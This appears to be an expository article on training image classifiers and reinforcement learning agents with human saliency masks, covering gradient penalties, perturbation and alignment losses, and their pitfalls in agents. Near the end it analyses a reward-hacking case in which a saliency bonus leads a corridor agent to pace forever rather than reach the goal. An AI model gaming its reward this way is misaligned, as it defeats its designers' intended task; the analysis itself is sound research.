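# Training reinforcement learning agents on human explanations: what carries over from supervised learning and what does not

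## How a classifier is trained on human explanations, and the terms of reinforcement learning

Explanation-guided training is a family of machine learning methods in which people give the correct answer for a training example and also mark the parts of the example that should count towards that answer. Researchers developed these methods mostly for supervised learning, where a model learns from examples labelled with the correct answer, and above all for image classifiers. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act over many steps without such labels. An agent that plays a video game receives rewards for how its actions turn out, but nobody tells it which action was correct at each moment. Several groups have still tried to train agents on human marks, using tools borrowed from work on classifiers.

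Decoy MNIST is a dataset that illustrates the problem those tools address. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made it from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by placing a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels in a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit. Its brightness was 255 − 25*y* for the digit *y*, so a 0 came with a white square and a 9 with a nearly black one. In the test images, the shade was random. When a small neural network was trained on Decoy MNIST instead of ordinary MNIST, its test accuracy fell from 96% to 55%, but the problem was not visible in its training accuracy, which rose from 98% to 99.6%.

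The grey square is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right output in training but is not a reason for it. Only a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used in training and those used later, revealed the harm. If the shades had also indicated the right output in the test images, the network would have appeared to perform very well.

### The gradient penalty

Ross and colleagues start from the input gradient, which is the derivative of a number that a network outputs with respect to each pixel of an input image. It has the same shape as the image. A large value at a pixel means that a small change there would change the output a lot, and a value near zero means that the output would hardly change. The input gradient is one kind of saliency map, which gives each part of an input a score that estimates how much it affects a chosen output, called the explained output. For one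 decoy image of a 7 that the network misclassified as a 3, the input gradient had large values at the swatch in the corner.

A person who sees this can object to it, and the objection takes the form of an annotation mask, a marking of the input regions that should or should not matter. Here the mask is a matrix *A* of zeros and ones with a row for each training example and a column for each input feature. An entry $A_{nd}=1$ declares feature *d* irrelevant for example *n*. For Decoy MNIST the ones cover the swatches. Training then minimises a loss with three terms:

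$$
L=\underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{k}-y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}}+\underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat y_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}}+\underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{regular}}
$$

In this formula, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class *k* for example *n*, $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which falls as the correct class gains probability. The second multiplies the input gradient by the mask, so that only the irrelevant features remain, and sums the squares. The third is a standard penalty on large weights.

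An explanation loss is any training term that penalises a model when its saliency disagrees with an annotation mask. The one used here, the gradient penalty, shrinks the output's sensitivity to regions marked irrelevant. In each training step, the program runs the images forward to get the probabilities, differentiates back to the pixels to get the saliency, and then differentiates the whole loss with respect to the weights. The last step needs second derivatives because the saliency is itself a derivative. The program computes the saliency from the sum of the log probabilities over all classes. Using only the predicted class's log probability worked about as well but was slightly less stable.

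Ross and colleagues decided against also requiring large gradients in the relevant regions, for two reasons. First, an image that is plainly a 7 lies far from the decision boundary, the surface that divides one answer from another, so a small change to a single pixel should not alter the prediction much. Small gradients on the digit's strokes are appropriate in that case, and a term that forced them up would make the model worse. Second, nobody knows in advance how large the gradients for relevant pixels should be, whereas those for irrelevant pixels should be zero.

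The penalty discourages the classifier from using the marked pixels but still allows it to, because people mark imprecisely. Deleting those pixels would be simpler, but the classifier could then never use one that was marked by mistake. Annotators can also skip most of the data, since a row of zeros in *A* makes the penalty zero for that example.

The usual way to choose a weight like $\lambda_1$ is to try several values and keep the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation data. But validation data from the same source contains the same shortcut, so this method would favor a model that relies on the shortcut. Ross and colleagues advise raising $\lambda_1$ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms have roughly the same magnitude. In most of their experiments that meant a value of 1,000, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. A much larger value outweighed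 the labels so heavily that the network did no better than guessing.

With the swatches masked, test accuracy on Decoy MNIST returned to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on ordinary MNIST. A second test used a table of numbers instead of pictures. The researchers combined two unrelated datasets, four measurements of iris flowers and thirty from breast tumours, so that either set of columns could predict the class. The network's accuracy averaged 92% over 350 random splits of the data, but fell to 81% when the researchers removed the iris columns from the test set. Networks trained with a penalty on the iris columns were almost exactly as accurate without those columns as with them.

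In both experiments, the experimenters had planted the fault themselves and knew exactly where to put the mask to repair it. The Toy Color experiment instead tests whether a mask can replace data. Its images are grids of 5 by 5 pixels in four colours, and two rules separate the classes equally well. In class 1, the four corners share a colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ; in class 2, neither holds. Without a mask, the network learned the corner rule at every restart. With a penalty on the corners, it switched to the other rule, but this required annotations on about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the dataset. Fifty annotated examples were enough when every training batch contained some of them.

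With a mask over everything except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. A mask over the corners lowered accuracy until the training set passed a certain size. The suggested reason is that corners can match in only 4 ways while three pixels can differ in 24, which makes the three-pixel rule harder to learn from examples. A mask therefore helps most when it directs the network to an easy rule, and the network may need more data when the mask excludes that rule.

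### Altered copies of the input

The gradient penalty applies only at the training examples, so a model can still use the shortcut between them. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* by fitting a small network to points in a plane, where the horizontal coordinate was the real feature and the vertical one the shortcut. Under the gradient penalty, the decision boundary was vertical at every training point but curved elsewhere, so the vertical coordinate still affected some answers. Heavy smoothing through the penalty on weights straightened the boundary, but it makes a model less flexible everywhere, including where it needs to curve. They also proved a version of the result for Gaussian processes, a statistical model of unknown functions. Even when the gradient with respect to the irrelevant feature is fixed at zero at every training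 point, the output still responds to that feature unless the function is very smooth.

Their alternative is to change the irrelevant region and require the same answer:

$$
\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+\epsilon\odot m),\,y\big)
$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, *m* is the mask of irrelevant features, and $\epsilon$ is a disturbance of at most $\kappa$ in each feature, which the mask restricts to irrelevant features. The training program searches for the disturbance that increases the loss most and trains the network to predict the label *y* despite it. An invariance loss penalises changes in the model's output when irrelevant regions are altered. The formula above achieves this effect through the label, since the network must still classify a 7 as a 7 when the swatch changes.

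A simpler form of the idea needs no new loss. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) proposed explanatory interactive learning, a loop between a learning program and a person. The program picks an example that would be informative to label, predicts an answer, and shows the person both the prediction and an explanation of it. If the answer is wrong, the person corrects it. If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts of the example that should not have mattered. The program then makes copies of the example with those parts randomized or replaced with parts from another example of the same class, and adds the copies to the training set with the original label. The method doesn't depend on gradients, so it works for any classifier.

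Teso and Kersting tested the copies on a decoy version of Fashion-MNIST, 70,000 small pictures of clothing with telltale patches in the corners. Without corrections, the network scored 48% on the test set. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised the score to 82%, and adding several raised it above the 85% reached with the gradient penalty. A program supplied the corrections, which were always right and complete, unlike those of a real annotator. On the Toy Color images, the same kind of correction steered a linear classifier that favours sparse rules (rules that use few features) but had little effect on one that does not. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) uses the same counterexample strategy for deep networks.

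Whoever makes the copies has to choose what replaces the irrelevant part. This is trivial for a grey square but harder for the background of a photograph or a word in a sentence. Ross and colleagues listed as one advantage of the gradient penalty that it requires no such choice. In comparisons by Heo and colleagues, however, training on altered inputs usually worked better. One test used photographs of plant leaves, where earlier classifiers had relied on the nutrient solution behind the leaf to tell sick plants from healthy ones. With the background replaced by a flat colour, accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 55% after ordinary training, 68% with the gradient penalty and 79% with worst-case disturbances.

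Altering inputs works less well when the irrelevant region is large, because there are too many ways to alter it. Heo and colleagues built a harder Decoy MNIST in which half of every image was decoy. Ordinary training scored 15%, the gradient penalty 73%, worst-case disturbances 68%, and the two methods together 97%. When they inspected the networks, they found that the gradient penalty had weakened the influence of both the decoy and the digit, while the disturbances had preserved the digit's influence but not fully removed the decoy's.

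### Pulling saliency towards the mask

The remaining form works on the whole saliency map. An alignment loss pulls the model's saliency or attention map towards the annotation mask, so it rewards saliency in the right place as well as discouraging it in the wrong one. In Yang, Bhusal and Rastogi (2025), in *Learning to Look*, the map *S* is a class activation map, a coarse picture of the regions that support a class, and the target *M* is a second map of the same size. After scaling both to sum to 1, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

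$$
\mathcal L_{\text{attn}}=\sum_{p} S_p\log\frac{S_p}{M_p}
$$

The sum is over the pixels *p*, and the loss is zero when the two maps are identical. Scaling the maps to sum to 1 fixes how saliency is spread over the image but not its absolute size. This also avoids the objection to enlarging relevant gradients, since nobody has to guess how large the saliency should be.

Yang and colleagues got their target maps from a vision-language model, a network trained on pictures and text, instead of from human annotators. They prompted it with the word "digit". They trained on the alignment loss alone for the first epochs, then added the classification loss. On Decoy MNIST, their method reached 96.2% accuracy, against 52.8% for the plain network and 99.0% for the gradient penalty. On Colored MNIST, where each digit has its own colour in training and the colours are reversed in the test, their method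 reached about 65% and the gradient penalty 0.1%, no better than the plain network. They do not say why. A plausible reason is that a mask marks locations, and colour is hard to separate from shape by location.

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies a related loss to vision transformers, a kind of image network. The loss averages −log of the relevance score over the pixels of the marked region, so minimizing it raises those scores. A second term keeps the fine-tuned model's predictions close to the original's, because a model trained only to raise relevance in the marked region can lose its ability to classify.

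One current use is chest X-rays, where the marks do come from people. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) trained classifiers for 14 findings on 12,000 images. Radiologists had drawn boxes around the findings, and images without any of them had no boxes and served as negative examples. Because one X-ray may show several findings, the program makes a separate map to explain the score for each finding and compares it only with the boxes for that finding. The loss is the share of the strong saliency that falls outside the boxes. It does not require the map to fill them, because a rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue.

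For one convolutional network, the share of saliency inside the boxes rose from 0.140 to 0.625, with most of the rise at the lowest weight Faruqui and Dubey tried. Classification barely changed, with F1, a score that combines missed findings and false alarms, going from 0.690 to 0.692. F1 rose in two of the three transformers and fell in the other. Each figure comes from a single training run, so these changes in F1 may be noise. Faruqui and Dubey also used the same saliency method to train the networks and to grade them, and they note that a better match with the boxes does not establish faithfulness, the degree to which a saliency map shows what changes the model's output.

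### An agent in a corridor

The terms of reinforcement learning are easiest to learn from a small game. A corridor has three squares, numbered 1 to 3 from the left, and a door beyond square 3. The player starts in square 1 and can step left or right, but stepping left from square 1 leaves the player there. Going through the door gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. Every other step gives a reward of 0.

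The state is the situation in which the agent has to choose, here the square it occupies. An action is one of the choices available to it. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in a state. Always going right is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every step. In a video game, the agent normally receives only the screen image and has to infer the rest of the situation from it. A single image may not show some things, such as which way a ball is moving. A simple remedy, described in *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), is to treat the last few frames together as the state.

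The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of future rewards with later rewards discounted:

$$
G_t=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots
$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a player who walks straight from square 1 to the door collects rewards of 0, 0 and 1, for a return of 0.81. Walking straight from square 3 gives a return of 1. A detour lowers the return by delaying the reward, even though no step has a negative reward.

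The state value *V*(*s*) is the expected return from state *s* under a given policy. The action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the policy. For the coin-tossing player, *V* in square 3 is about 0.74, because half the time the next step leads away from the door. *Q* is 1 for stepping right and about 0.47 for stepping left. The advantage, *Q* minus *V*, measures how much better or worse an action is than the policy's usual choice. Here it is +0.26 for right and −0.26 for left.

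Nobody hands the agent these numbers. Q-learning estimates them from play, and it relies on an equation that holds for the best possible policy:

$$
Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]
$$

Here *R*(*s*, *a*) is the expected reward for the action and *s*′ is the state that follows. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. Q-learning turns this into a correction after every step, with a step size $\eta$:

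$$
Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\,\big[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,\big]
$$

Suppose all estimates start at 0, $\eta$ is 0.5, and the player walks straight to the door three times. Each walk extends the reward's effect back by one square, and the effect weakens as it spreads. On the first walk, only the estimate for going right from square 3 changes. Its target is 1, so it rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the estimate for going right from square 2 has a target of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and rises to 0.225. On the third, the estimate for going right from square 1 has a target of about 0.20 and rises to about 0.10, while its correct value is 0.81.

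The quantity $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ is a bootstrapped target, a training target built partly from the learner's own estimate of the next state's value. It was wrong for square 1 because the estimate for square 2 was wrong, and it will shift as that estimate improves, whereas the label of a handwritten 7 stays the same throughout training. For games with screen images, a neural network replaces the table of estimates. It takes in the image and outputs a *Q* for each action, and training moves those outputs towards their targets. The agent then picks the action with the highest *Q*, apart from an occasional random one to explore alternatives. Murphy warns that Q-learning may fail to converge with approximate estimates like these.

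The other main approach adjusts the policy itself, making actions more probable when good returns follow them. Returns vary a lot from one game to the next, so this signal is noisy. Actor-critic training reduces the noise by learning two things at once. The actor is the policy. The critic is an estimate of value, often *V*, which learns from bootstrapped targets much as *Q* does:

$$
V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\eta\,\big[\,r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,\big]
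$$

The actor learns from the difference between the return that followed an action and the critic's estimate, which is an estimate of the advantage. If the coin-tossing player steps right from square 3 and earns 1 when the critic's estimate was 0.74, the difference of 0.26 makes the player more likely to step right from that square next time. An explanation of this kind of agent can show which pixels affect the probability of an action or which affect the state value, and the two sets of pixels may differ.

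The corridor has a sparse reward, one that is zero at nearly every step. With three squares this is harmless, because a player who chooses each move by coin toss reaches the door after 12 steps on average. With fifty squares the average is 2,550. Until the first success every reward is zero, and so is every bootstrapped target if the estimates started at zero, so the agent learns nothing from those steps. A person watching could point to the door within a second. In the Toy Color experiment a good mask replaced thousands of labelled examples, and researchers hope that pointing to the door might spare an agent a comparable amount of wandering.

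## Why the supervised method does not carry over directly

A programmer could adapt the loss of Ross and colleagues to a game-playing agent with few changes, by replacing the cross-entropy with the agent's usual training loss and keeping the penalty on the masked pixels. But the loss relies on conditions that hold for a classifier and not for an agent in a game: every image has a correct label, the labels stay the same throughout training, and the classifier's answers don't affect which images come next. The meaning of the mask is also less definite in a game than on a picture of a handwritten 7.

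### Choosing the explained output

The gradient penalty requires choosing a quantity to differentiate with respect to the pixels. For a classifier, the choice made little difference, since the log probability of the predicted class worked about as well as the sum over all classes. For an agent, the candidates include the action value *Q*, the state value *V*, the advantage and the probability of an action, which can depend on different parts of the same screen.

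Take a game with two doors. A sign *g* names the door, left or right, that gives a reward of 1 now, and the other door gives 0. A gauge shows a number *n*, and the agent receives a reward of *n* one step later whatever it does, after which the game ends. With a discount factor of 0.9,

$$
Q(s,a)=\mathbf 1[a=g]+0.9\,n,\qquad V^*(s)=1+0.9\,n
$$

The term $\mathbf 1[a=g]$ is 1 when the agent opens the door on the sign and 0 otherwise. $V^*$ is the state value under the best policy, which always follows the sign and so always collects the 1. Subtracting *V* from *Q* gives an advantage of 0 for the door on the sign and −1 for the other. Two changes to the screen have these effects:

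| Change on the screen | *Q* of the right-hand door | *V* under the best policy | Advantage of the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flips from right to left | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Gauge rises by 1 | +0.9 | +0.9 | 0 |

If an experimenter asks people what matters for choosing a door, their masks will mark the sign as relevant and the gauge as irrelevant. These masks are correct for the advantage but wrong on both counts for *V*, which changes with the gauge and not with the sign. For *Q*, which depends on both, they are right about the sign and wrong about the gauge.

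This mismatch can make the critic's value estimates wrong. Suppose the gauge shows 0 or 2 equally often, and the critic is a straight line, $\hat V=b+wn$, trained to minimize squared error plus a gradient penalty $\lambda w^2$ on the gauge. The minimum is at $w=0.9/(1+\lambda)$. Without the penalty, the slope is 0.9, which is correct. With $\lambda=1$, it falls to 0.45. With a very large $\lambda$, the critic outputs about 1.9 for every screen, although the correct values are 1 and 2.8.

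The actor, which learns from the return minus the critic's estimate, then gets a noisy signal. With a correct critic, the difference is 0 after the correct door and −1 after the wrong one. With the flat critic, opening the correct door when the gauge shows 0 gives 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, while opening the wrong door when the gauge shows 2 gives 1.8 − 1.9 = −0.1. The averages are still 0 and −1, because the gauge adds the same amount whichever door the agent opens. The actor can therefore still learn to follow the sign, but it needs more games.

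Ross and colleagues found it slightly more stable to sum over the outputs, but this would be the worst choice in a Q-learning agent. Summing *Q* over both doors gives 1 + 1.8*n*, so the sign cancels out and the gauge counts double. The advantage can also fail. If a policy always picks the action with the highest *Q*, the advantage of that action is zero whatever the screen shows, so it has no saliency. The gap between the two action values, or the probability of opening one of the doors, would suit the mask.

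*CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless explained the state value in its game-playing agents, because there was no known correct action whose score it could use instead. This is less odd in a shooting game than in the two-door game, since an approaching monster affects both what the agent should do and the score it can expect.

The parts of the screen that matter to *V* also depend on the policy. If the agent always opens the right-hand door, its state value is $\mathbf 1[g=\text{right}]+0.9n$, and flipping the sign changes it by 1. If the agent tosses a coin to choose a door, its state value is 0.5 + 0.9*n*, and the sign has no effect. An agent could well start by choosing at random, then settle on the right-hand door, and finally learn to read the sign. The sign would be irrelevant to its state value at first, then relevant, then irrelevant again, although the game had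 not changed. This doesn't happen with a classifier, because the digit in a picture doesn't depend on how well the network classifies it.

The discount factor also matters. With $\gamma=0$, the gauge has no effect on any of these numbers. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) compares human gaze in video games with the saliency maps of actor-critic agents at different stages of learning and with different discount factors. For a given game, the maps of agents from five random starts agreed closely enough for the researchers to average them.

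### When almost every reward is zero

The gradient penalty can affect which parts of the input a network uses only if the network's output already depends on the input. In a classifier, training on labels creates this dependence from the first batch. A network that gives each of ten digits a probability of 0.1 for every image has a cross-entropy of about 2.3 per image, and training can lower this only by making the output depend on the image.

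In the corridor with fifty squares, an estimate of *Q* = 0 for every square and action fits every target perfectly until the agent first reaches the door. The derivative of this estimate with respect to every pixel is also zero, so it satisfies the gradient penalty and the mask has no influence on what the network learns. A real network starts with small random outputs, but training on zero rewards flattens them. The advice to give the two terms similar magnitudes does not help when both are close to zero, and a weight that balances them once rewards arrive may be far off at the start.

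An alignment loss has the opposite fault. It compares the shape of the saliency map with the mask, so it can stay large when the agent's outputs are tiny. Suppose an estimate of *Q* is wrong by 0.01, for a squared error of 0.0001. Suppose also that the saliency map has a value of 0.5 at every pixel, while the mask consists of zeros and ones. The mean squared difference between the map and the mask is then 0.25. With a weight of 0.1, it adds 0.025 to the loss, 250 times as much as the error in *Q*. Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021) used this weight for an alignment loss of this kind in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, and with it their agent learned no usable policy in any of five tasks.

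Even after the first success, the reinforcement learning term would be much smaller than the alignment term. A single error of 1 on the last step, averaged over the 2,550 steps that a coin-tossing player needs to reach the door, is about 0.0004 per step, roughly a sixtieth of the alignment term's 0.025. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the weight updates depend on the gradients of the two terms, not their sizes. The alignment loss also shrinks as the network learns to match the masks, but by then the network may have spent most of its training on predicting where people draw boxes.

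A mask also does not show which action to take. In the two-door game, a network that depended only on the sign but always preferred the wrong door would have the same saliency map as a network that plays perfectly. In Toy Color, the mask could replace thousands of examples because every remaining image had a label, and once the network relied on the corners, a few labels were enough to teach it how to use them. An agent has to learn which action to take from rewards.

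The mask also does not shorten the search for the first reward. An agent that moves at random takes just as long to reach the door with a perfect mask as without one, because the mask changes how the network processes a frame and not where the agent walks. The mask can only save time after that first reward. If it focuses the network on the door, the agent may need fewer successes to learn which way to walk, and the network may recognise the door sooner in a corridor with different walls. A person who wants to shorten the initial search would do better to tell the agent "go right" than to point to the door.

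### Errors that spread through the targets

Because Q-learning builds its targets from the network's own estimates, an explanation loss that changes the estimate for one state also changes the training targets for the states that lead there. Suppose the loss lowers the best action's *Q* by 0.2 and the discount factor is 0.9. The target one step earlier falls by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Once training has propagated the change, the estimate ten steps earlier is too low by $0.9^{10}\times 0.2$, or about 0.07. With a discount factor of 0.99, which Guan et al. and Hundal et al. both used, the error takes about 100 steps to shrink that far.

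A penalty can also do harm in a classifier. Because all images share the same weights, lowering the probability of a 7 on one image may lower it on others. But the labels of those images stay fixed, so training on them counteracts the error. In Q-learning, the targets for earlier states change with the error, and nothing in those states' training data contradicts the new value. Only actual rewards can correct it, and when rewards are sparse, the nearest one may be hundreds of steps away. Many programs compute their targets from an older copy of the network, which delays the error's spread but doesn't stop it. The explanation loss is also applied again at every training step, so the error doesn't fade as a single early mistake would.

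Upward errors spread more easily than downward ones because the target uses the highest action value. Suppose two actions have estimated values of 0.50 and 0.45, and the discount factor is 0.9. Lowering the first by 0.2 makes the second the best, and the target one step earlier falls by only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. Raising the second by 0.2 instead brings it to 0.65, and the earlier target rises by 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135. In both cases the agent now prefers a different action, although no reward supports the change.

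Training on altered copies of the input has a related weakness in reinforcement learning. Teso and Kersting could give each copy the original label because that label was correct. An agent can only label a copy with a bootstrapped target or its own current estimate. If that value is wrong, training on the copies teaches the network the same error on more inputs.

The choice of output also matters for an invariance loss. In the two-door game, changing the gauge from 0 to 2 raises both action values by 1.8, as it should. A loss that penalised any change in *Q* would therefore be wrong, even if every target were correct. Penalising only changes in the difference between the two action values would be harmless, because the gauge doesn't affect that difference.

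### Inputs that depend on the policy

The images in Decoy MNIST were fixed before training began. An agent's training data come from its own play, so a person marks frames produced by the agent's policy at that moment. In the fifty-square corridor, a coin-tossing player spends about half its steps in the first 15 squares and about 4% in the ten squares nearest the door. A player who walks straight to the door spends 20% of the game in those ten squares, so the agent's own improvement causes a distribution shift. If an annotator marks 1,000 frames of the early agent's play, only about 40 will show the part of the corridor where it earns its reward.

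The same gap between recorded and visited states occurs in behaviour cloning, the supervised training of a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, and there a theorem limits the damage. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, considered a task of *T* steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Suppose that on the states the expert visits, the copy chooses a different action with an average probability of $\epsilon$. Its expected total cost *J* then satisfies

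$$
J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon
$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert and $\hat\pi$ the copy. The square comes from mistakes that lead to further mistakes. After its first wrong action, the copy may be in a state that the expert never visited, where the recordings offer no guidance, and it may go wrong at every remaining step. A first mistake at step *t* then costs up to *T* − *t* + 1. With an error probability of $\epsilon$ at each step, the expected extra cost is at most $\epsilon T(T+1)/2$, which is no more than $T^2\epsilon$.

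For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the bound is 10. If the copy never recovers from a mistake, it makes about 4.9 wrong moves on average. A classifier with the same error rate makes an average of 0.1 mistakes on 100 unrelated images. Doubling the number of images doubles the classifier's expected mistakes, but doubling the number of steps quadruples the bound. A copy that can recover from its mistakes does much better than this worst case.

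The theorem is about actions, not saliency maps, but a network that learns from masks has a similar problem. Matching the masks on recorded frames doesn't guarantee that it will match what a person would mark on other frames, and a distraction in one unmarked room can send the agent into others. Unlike a clone, a reinforcement learning agent keeps collecting rewards in the states it reaches and can correct its actions there, but it doesn't collect new masks.

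Someone or something has to keep supplying masks for new frames. A person can mark frames at intervals throughout training, but this takes hours. A second network can learn to predict the masks, but Guan and colleagues point out that its predictions may fail on unseen states. Yang and colleagues got their target maps from a vision-language model, which would have to process every new frame as the agent plays. Hundal and colleagues left a similar baseline out of their game experiments for this reason. A simulator that tracks the position of every object can produce masks automatically, though someone still has to decide which objects matter.

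That decision is difficult when an object matters only later. Imagine a game in which the agent must pick up a key and carry it to a distant door, and an icon in the corner of the screen shows whether it has the key. Opening the door gives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state twenty steps from the door is worth about 0.8 if the agent has the key, and less if it doesn't, because the agent would have to go back for it. A ledge and a monster are between the agent and the door. A person asked to mark what matters for the next jump will mark the ledge and the monster, and probably not the icon.

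If the training program treats everything unmarked as irrelevant, the gradient penalty pushes the network to give the same value to states with and without the key icon. The bootstrapped target for picking up the key is the discounted value of the next state. If that state is worth no more than the one without the key, picking up the key has no advantage over leaving it. The mask was a sensible answer to a question about the jump, but it keeps the reward at the door from raising the value of picking up the key.

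Something similar happened when Guan and colleagues used a program to produce the masks for the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player needs a key to leave the first room. The program marked objects such as the key, the ladders and the monster only when the agent was near them. This may have done little harm because their method did not require *Q* to concentrate on the marks, but it could have done more with a stricter loss.

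Records of where people look have the same gap. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* distinguishes overt attention, which an eye tracker can record, from covert attention to things that a person keeps in memory. A player who remembers the key doesn't need to look at it. The paper therefore adds a measure that counts it as an error when an agent ignores places where people looked, but not when it attends to other places. Ross and colleagues' masks similarly mark only what is irrelevant and leave the rest unconstrained. In a reinforcement learning task, though, a person can seldom be sure that an object will never matter to the agent.

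### A term in the loss or a bonus in the reward

Everything so far concerns an explanation term in the loss. A designer can also put it in the reward, and the two placements affect the agent differently. Let $S_\theta(s)$ be the saliency map of a network with weights $\theta$ in state *s*, and *M*(*s*) the mask. With the term in the loss, training minimises

$$
L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\lambda\,E\big(S_\theta(s),M(s)\big)
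$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the agent's usual loss and *E* measures the disagreement between map and mask. The program differentiates *E* with respect to the weights, so it changes the map directly, in whatever states the training batch contains. With the term in the reward, the agent receives

$$
r'_t=r_t+\mu\,e_t
$$

where $e_t$ is a score for the explanation at step *t* and $\mu$ its weight. The program treats $e_t$ as a plain number and doesn't differentiate it. The score becomes part of the return, so training makes actions more probable when high scores follow them.

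If the agent gets a reward bonus when its explanations score well, the saliency method need not be differentiable, and there are no second derivatives to compute. The bonus can also be nonzero at every step, which helps when reward is sparse. But the agent can then raise its return by going to states where its explanations score well, whether or not it does anything useful there.

In the corridor with three squares, suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.2 at every step where its saliency map covers the door, and the map always covers it. From square 3, going through the door gives a return of 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and ends the game. Pacing between squares 2 and 3 forever gives 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2. The best policy for this reward therefore never goes through the door, and the same is true for any bonus above 1/9. An explanation loss doesn't create this incentive because it is not part of the return, but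 it can still distort the values in the ways described above.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids the problem. It has the form $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is a fixed score for each state, so the agent loses on leaving a high-scoring state whatever it gained by entering. A bonus for each step with a good saliency map doesn't have this form, and the map's score also changes as the network learns.

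Published systems with an explanation term in the reward do exist. Rezazadeh, Chergui and Mangues-Bafalluy (2023), in *Explanation-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy 6G RAN Slicing*, trained agents to divide the capacity of a simulated mobile network among three services with different limits on delay. Each agent's input consists of three measurements: signal quality, traffic and remaining capacity. The saliency method is SHAP, which divides the difference between an output and its average among the input features. The program converts the absolute SHAP values $\alpha_l$ of each example into proportions and computes their entropy, which is low when one feature dominates:

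$$
p_l=\frac{e^{|\alpha_l|}}{\sum_{l'}e^{|\alpha_{l'}|}},\qquad H=-\sum_l p_l\log p_l,\qquad r_{\text{XRL}}=\frac{1}{\max_k H_k}
$$

The maximum is over the examples *k* in a batch. With three features and natural logarithms, *H* is at most 1.10, so the bonus is at least 0.91, and it grows as the SHAP values concentrate on one feature. For the service with the strictest limit, the median delay was 1.9 milliseconds with the bonus and 3.5 without it. For another service, the highest share of dropped traffic, excluding outliers, was 5.2% with the bonus and 7.9% without it.

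This formula does not use a human mask. It rewards concentrated explanations, so a network that relied entirely on the wrong feature would receive the same bonus as one that relied on the right one. In the two-door game, an agent that relied only on the gauge would receive the full bonus.

The bonus also may not guide individual choices, because the program computes it from a batch of 32 past steps drawn from memory and adds it to the reward for the next action, whatever that action is. Adding a constant *c* to the reward at every step of a game that never ends raises all action values by *c*/(1 − $\gamma$), or 100*c* at the discount factor of 0.99 used here, and leaves their order unchanged. This bonus is not quite constant, but it varies with the batch rather than the merits of the action, so it is hard to attribute the gains to the explanations. *Explanation-Guided Federated Deep Reinforcement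 Learning for Joint Resource Allocation and Scheduling* (2026) adds the same inverse entropy of SHAP values to the reward for agents that manage radio links to sensors.

*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes human marks in the reward when training vision-language models to answer questions about pictures. The model acts by writing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The picture stays the same, but each token changes the text that the next one depends on. For 8,080 questions, the training data include a box that a person drew around the part of the picture needed for the answer. The reward is the sum of three scores: 1 for a correct answer, 1 for the required format, and the share of the model's saliency that falls inside the box.

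The training program samples eight answers to each question and standardises their rewards within the group, so each answer is judged only against the other seven. This gives the saliency score more influence on hard questions. If all eight answers are wrong but well formatted, they earn the same task reward, as in the sparse-reward problem, and only saliency separates them. When half of those answers have 30% of their saliency in the box and half have 34%, standardising makes that difference count as much as the difference between correct and wrong answers in other groups. Training then makes the wrong answers with more saliency in the box more likely.

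In *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026) trained a newer model with this method and tested it on 25 sets of questions. The model's mean score was 63.6, against 63.5 for the same training without a saliency reward, though its average rank across the 25 sets was somewhat better. Their own method takes its target regions from the model's text instead of from human boxes. A second network finds the objects that each step of the model's reasoning mentions, and the model earns a reward when its attention falls on them. This method's mean score was 64.3, compared with 63.4 when the target was a fixed rectangle in the centre of the picture.

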